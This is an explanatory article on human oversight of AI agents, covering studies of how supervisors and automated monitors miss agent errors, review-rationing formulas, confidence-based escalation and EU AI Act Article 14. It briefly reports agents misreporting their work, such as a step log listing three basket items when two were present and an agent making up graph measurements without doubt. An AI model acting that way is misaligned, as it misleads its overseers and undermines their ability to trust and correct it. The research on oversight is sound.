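A supervisor can stop an agent before an error spreads, but has little time to do so. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. The median run lasted 27 steps, and the decisive error came at a median of step 7, when the agent could often still have recovered. An automatic monitor flagged only 3.7 to 8.7% of the failures before recovery became impossible.

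People may not be watching when an agent reaches step 7. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews in which one user described giving an agent a prompt, doing something else and coming back to inspect the result. Another watched YouTube while a coding agent worked.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed 12 employees of a technology company supervising a web-browsing agent. The interface, Magentic-UI, listed every step with summaries and screenshots. Users could edit the plan, watch the browser and take over at any time. The participants ran three tasks at once, because people often want such agents to do several things in parallel.

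One errand was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two of the 12 people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

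The step log could also be wrong. When one user ordered a pizza with side dishes, the agent had put three items in the basket according to the log. The user believed this, but the browser showed only two.

### Reviewing a finished result

A shorter display might help reviewers find the important steps. In a second study with 12 people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three summaries of finished runs. Reviewers recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to the evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain part of the gap. Reviewers who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

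The team then added the requirements and assumptions to the full step log and linked each one to the relevant screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with the original log. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original log | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Average time when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
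| Average confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that reviewers found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct judgments with the new display came from accepting two right answers that reviewers had rejected with the original log. The new display therefore didn't help this group find more errors, and it made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

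The checklist may be part of the reason, because it showed a green tick when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. The study had only 12 participants, so it can't rule out a modest benefit, but it doesn't support treating a ticked requirement as independent evidence.

A picture of how data moved through the task helped reviewers more. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, turned the record of a finished run into a graph with a box for each step and lines for the data that passed between them. Twenty regular users of AI agents judged whether tasks had succeeded. They were wrong in 8 of 23 sessions with the graph and 16 of 23 without it, though how much the graph helped depended on the error.

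| Error | Correct judgments without the graph | Correct judgments with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of news articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Non-fiction books didn't go to a separate sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent added customer reviews that were already in the sheet | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent accepted a fictional place as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

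The first two errors changed the graph's structure. One participant saw branches leading to two sheets and realised that a third was missing. The fictional place was an error of content, and the graph looked the same as it would have with a real place.

Both structural errors came from the prompt, which the agent had followed. Participants could notice the errors because the researchers had also given them a separate description of the task's purpose. A reviewer with only the prompt would lack that evidence.

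Reviewers did best when they compared sources, for example by checking the request against the output. They were right in 17 of the 23 sessions where they did this, but in only 1 of the 10 where they looked at the output alone. One person accepted a faulty screening of job applicants because three CVs had gone in and three rows had come out. More careful people may be more likely to compare sources, so the comparison may not explain the whole difference. Every task contained an error, so the study couldn't show whether the graph also leads people to reject correct work.

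### Confidence in code that contains a defect

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on 36 people who used a coding agent to write six short Python functions each. A third of the functions were correct. Another third had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and the rest had a silent defect but passed them. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

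Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect (79%), they then rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Reviewers went beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but many of their extra checks couldn't have revealed the defect. For example, one function had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its work, would not necessarily expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

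Participants examined a task-specific risk in 40 cases and produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 of them. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 cases and repaired the code in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Programming skill also seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the function, so the overall 39% is not a general detection rate.

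These results are consistent with automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and look too little for evidence against it. A visible failure may interrupt this bias only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the team treats the result as suggestive.

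Showing people their own results may have a more lasting effect. After three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. More of their checks addressed the task's requirements, though they didn't check more often. Practice could explain some of this improvement.

### Auditing afterwards

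An auditor can read the whole record without delaying the work, and can compare many runs. Wang and colleagues did this kind of audit when they searched old records and found final answers that no agent had written.

Some organisations already require both independent review and a lasting record. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes how Idaho National Laboratory used coding agents to extend a fusion-energy simulator that follows a nuclear quality standard. A person other than the contributor must verify each change, and approval by another AI agent doesn't count. Banks similarly have independent staff validate their models.

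In one case, an agent had to reproduce a published equation for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, trapped in a ceramic. The agent left out a term that the paper described ambiguously, so the simulation overestimated the trapped tritium. Automated checks alone did not catch the omission, but human review and extensive testing did. In another case, an agent asked to read measurements from a graph made some of them up without expressing any doubt, and the team eventually read the values by hand.

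Each contribution also includes a log of the agent's session so that someone can reconstruct how the code was written. The team found that AI-written summaries of these logs shortened or obscured some of the agent's decisions, so an auditor should work from the original log.

The volume of work makes careful review harder. One of these cases took about six hours with an agent, while a comparable one had taken an experienced contributor four to five days, so reviewers may receive new work much faster than before. The comparison is informal, and the account comes from the developers themselves, who don't report how many errors their reviewers missed.

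An audit comes too late for anyone who has already acted on a wrong answer. It can still lead to corrections, and the organisation can use the error rate it measures to decide how much review the next cases need.

### Rationing review

People can't examine everything an agent produces, so an organisation has to choose. It should send a case to a reviewer when

p × d × H > k,

where p is the probability that the agent's answer is wrong, d is the probability that the reviewer catches the error, H is the harm this avoids, and k is the cost of the review.

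Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases. An uncaught error costs 500, a review costs 20, and reviewers catch 60% of errors. Software flags 200 cases as doubtful, and 20% of those are wrong, compared with 2.5% of the other 800. Reviewing a flagged case avoids an expected loss of 0.20 × 0.60 × 500 = 60, more than the 20 it costs. Reviewing any other case avoids only 0.025 × 0.60 × 500 = 7.50.

| Policy | Cost of review | Harm avoided | Net benefit |
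|---|---|---|---|
| Review the 200 flagged cases | 4,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| Review all 1,000 cases | 20,000 | 18,000 | −2,000 |

Reviewing only the flagged cases is the better policy, although 36 of the 60 errors still get through. If reviewers caught 30% of the errors in those cases instead of 60%, the net benefit would fall from 8,000 to 2,000. If they caught less than 20%, even the flagged cases would not be worth reviewing.

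A reviewer's chance of catching an error depends on the evidence they receive. For a mislabelled figure, that chance is close to zero if nothing shows what the figure measures, so supplying a data dictionary may help more than adding a second reviewer. A full calculation of the benefit of review would also include the loss when reviewers reject correct answers.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much review different agents need. Their test used 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave an answer and stated its confidence, and a case went to a person if the confidence was below a threshold. The reliability of the whole system is

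R = s × a + (1 − s) × h,

where s is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those answers, and h is the share of reviewed cases that people resolve correctly.

Without human review, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review in 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 29.6%. As a safety margin, the team set each threshold to reach 81% on a separate half of the questions. By the formula, either agent would have needed review in nearly half of cases to reach 81% if the cases had been chosen at random. Stated confidence was therefore a useful guide to errors for both agents, and apparently a better one for Sonnet 5.

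These figures assume that h is 90%. Chatrath and colleagues didn't have people review the cases, and they point out that no review policy could then raise reliability above 90%. In the workflow study, 65% of judgments made with the graph were correct. If reviewers resolved only that share of randomly chosen cases correctly, review would make either agent's results worse, though clinicians who review medical records may do much better. An organisation has to measure h for its own reviewers before it relies on such a calculation.

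An agent's confidence is also an unreliable sign of errors it has no reason to suspect. It may be quite sure of its answer after misreading the request or receiving an outdated price. Reviewers could estimate how many such errors go unflagged by checking a random sample of the unflagged cases against the original sources.

Software can also flag individual steps, so that people don't have to read the whole run. In *VeriLA*, Sung, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a program to do this from human labels, but the labels were uncertain. Three people judged each of 1,975 steps in solutions to grade-school maths problems, and they agreed on only 973. An organisation that measures its reviewers against human labels needs to settle such disagreements first.

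### Article 14 and mandatory review

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems for screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

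- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop

The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments delayed this to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that only answers the savings question would not normally be high-risk.

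There is a good case for requiring human review of consequential work. A person may know why a request was made or have a source the agent lacked. The reviewers at Idaho National Laboratory found an error that automated checks had missed. Naming a reviewer who has the authority to reject the work also makes clear who is responsible for accepting it.

But people who know a system's limits can still miss its errors. Participants in the coding experiment knew that passing the tests didn't prove the code correct, yet they left 61% of the silent defects in place. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that listing and summarising an agent's steps can create "an illusion of accountability".

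Mandatory review can increase the number of errors that cause harm if it replaces a better check. Suppose 5% of an agent's answers are wrong and users catch half of the errors, so 2.5% of all answers are wrong and uncaught. If the organisation then adds a reviewer who catches 40% of the errors, and users stop checking because someone has approved the answers, that share rises to 3%.

Mandatory review is easiest to justify when an error would be serious or hard to reverse, and when the reviewer has the original sources, enough time and the authority to say no. Organisations should also test whether review works instead of relying on the reviewers' confidence. They can plant known errors among ordinary cases, as these experiments did, count how many the reviewers find, and show the reviewers what they missed.
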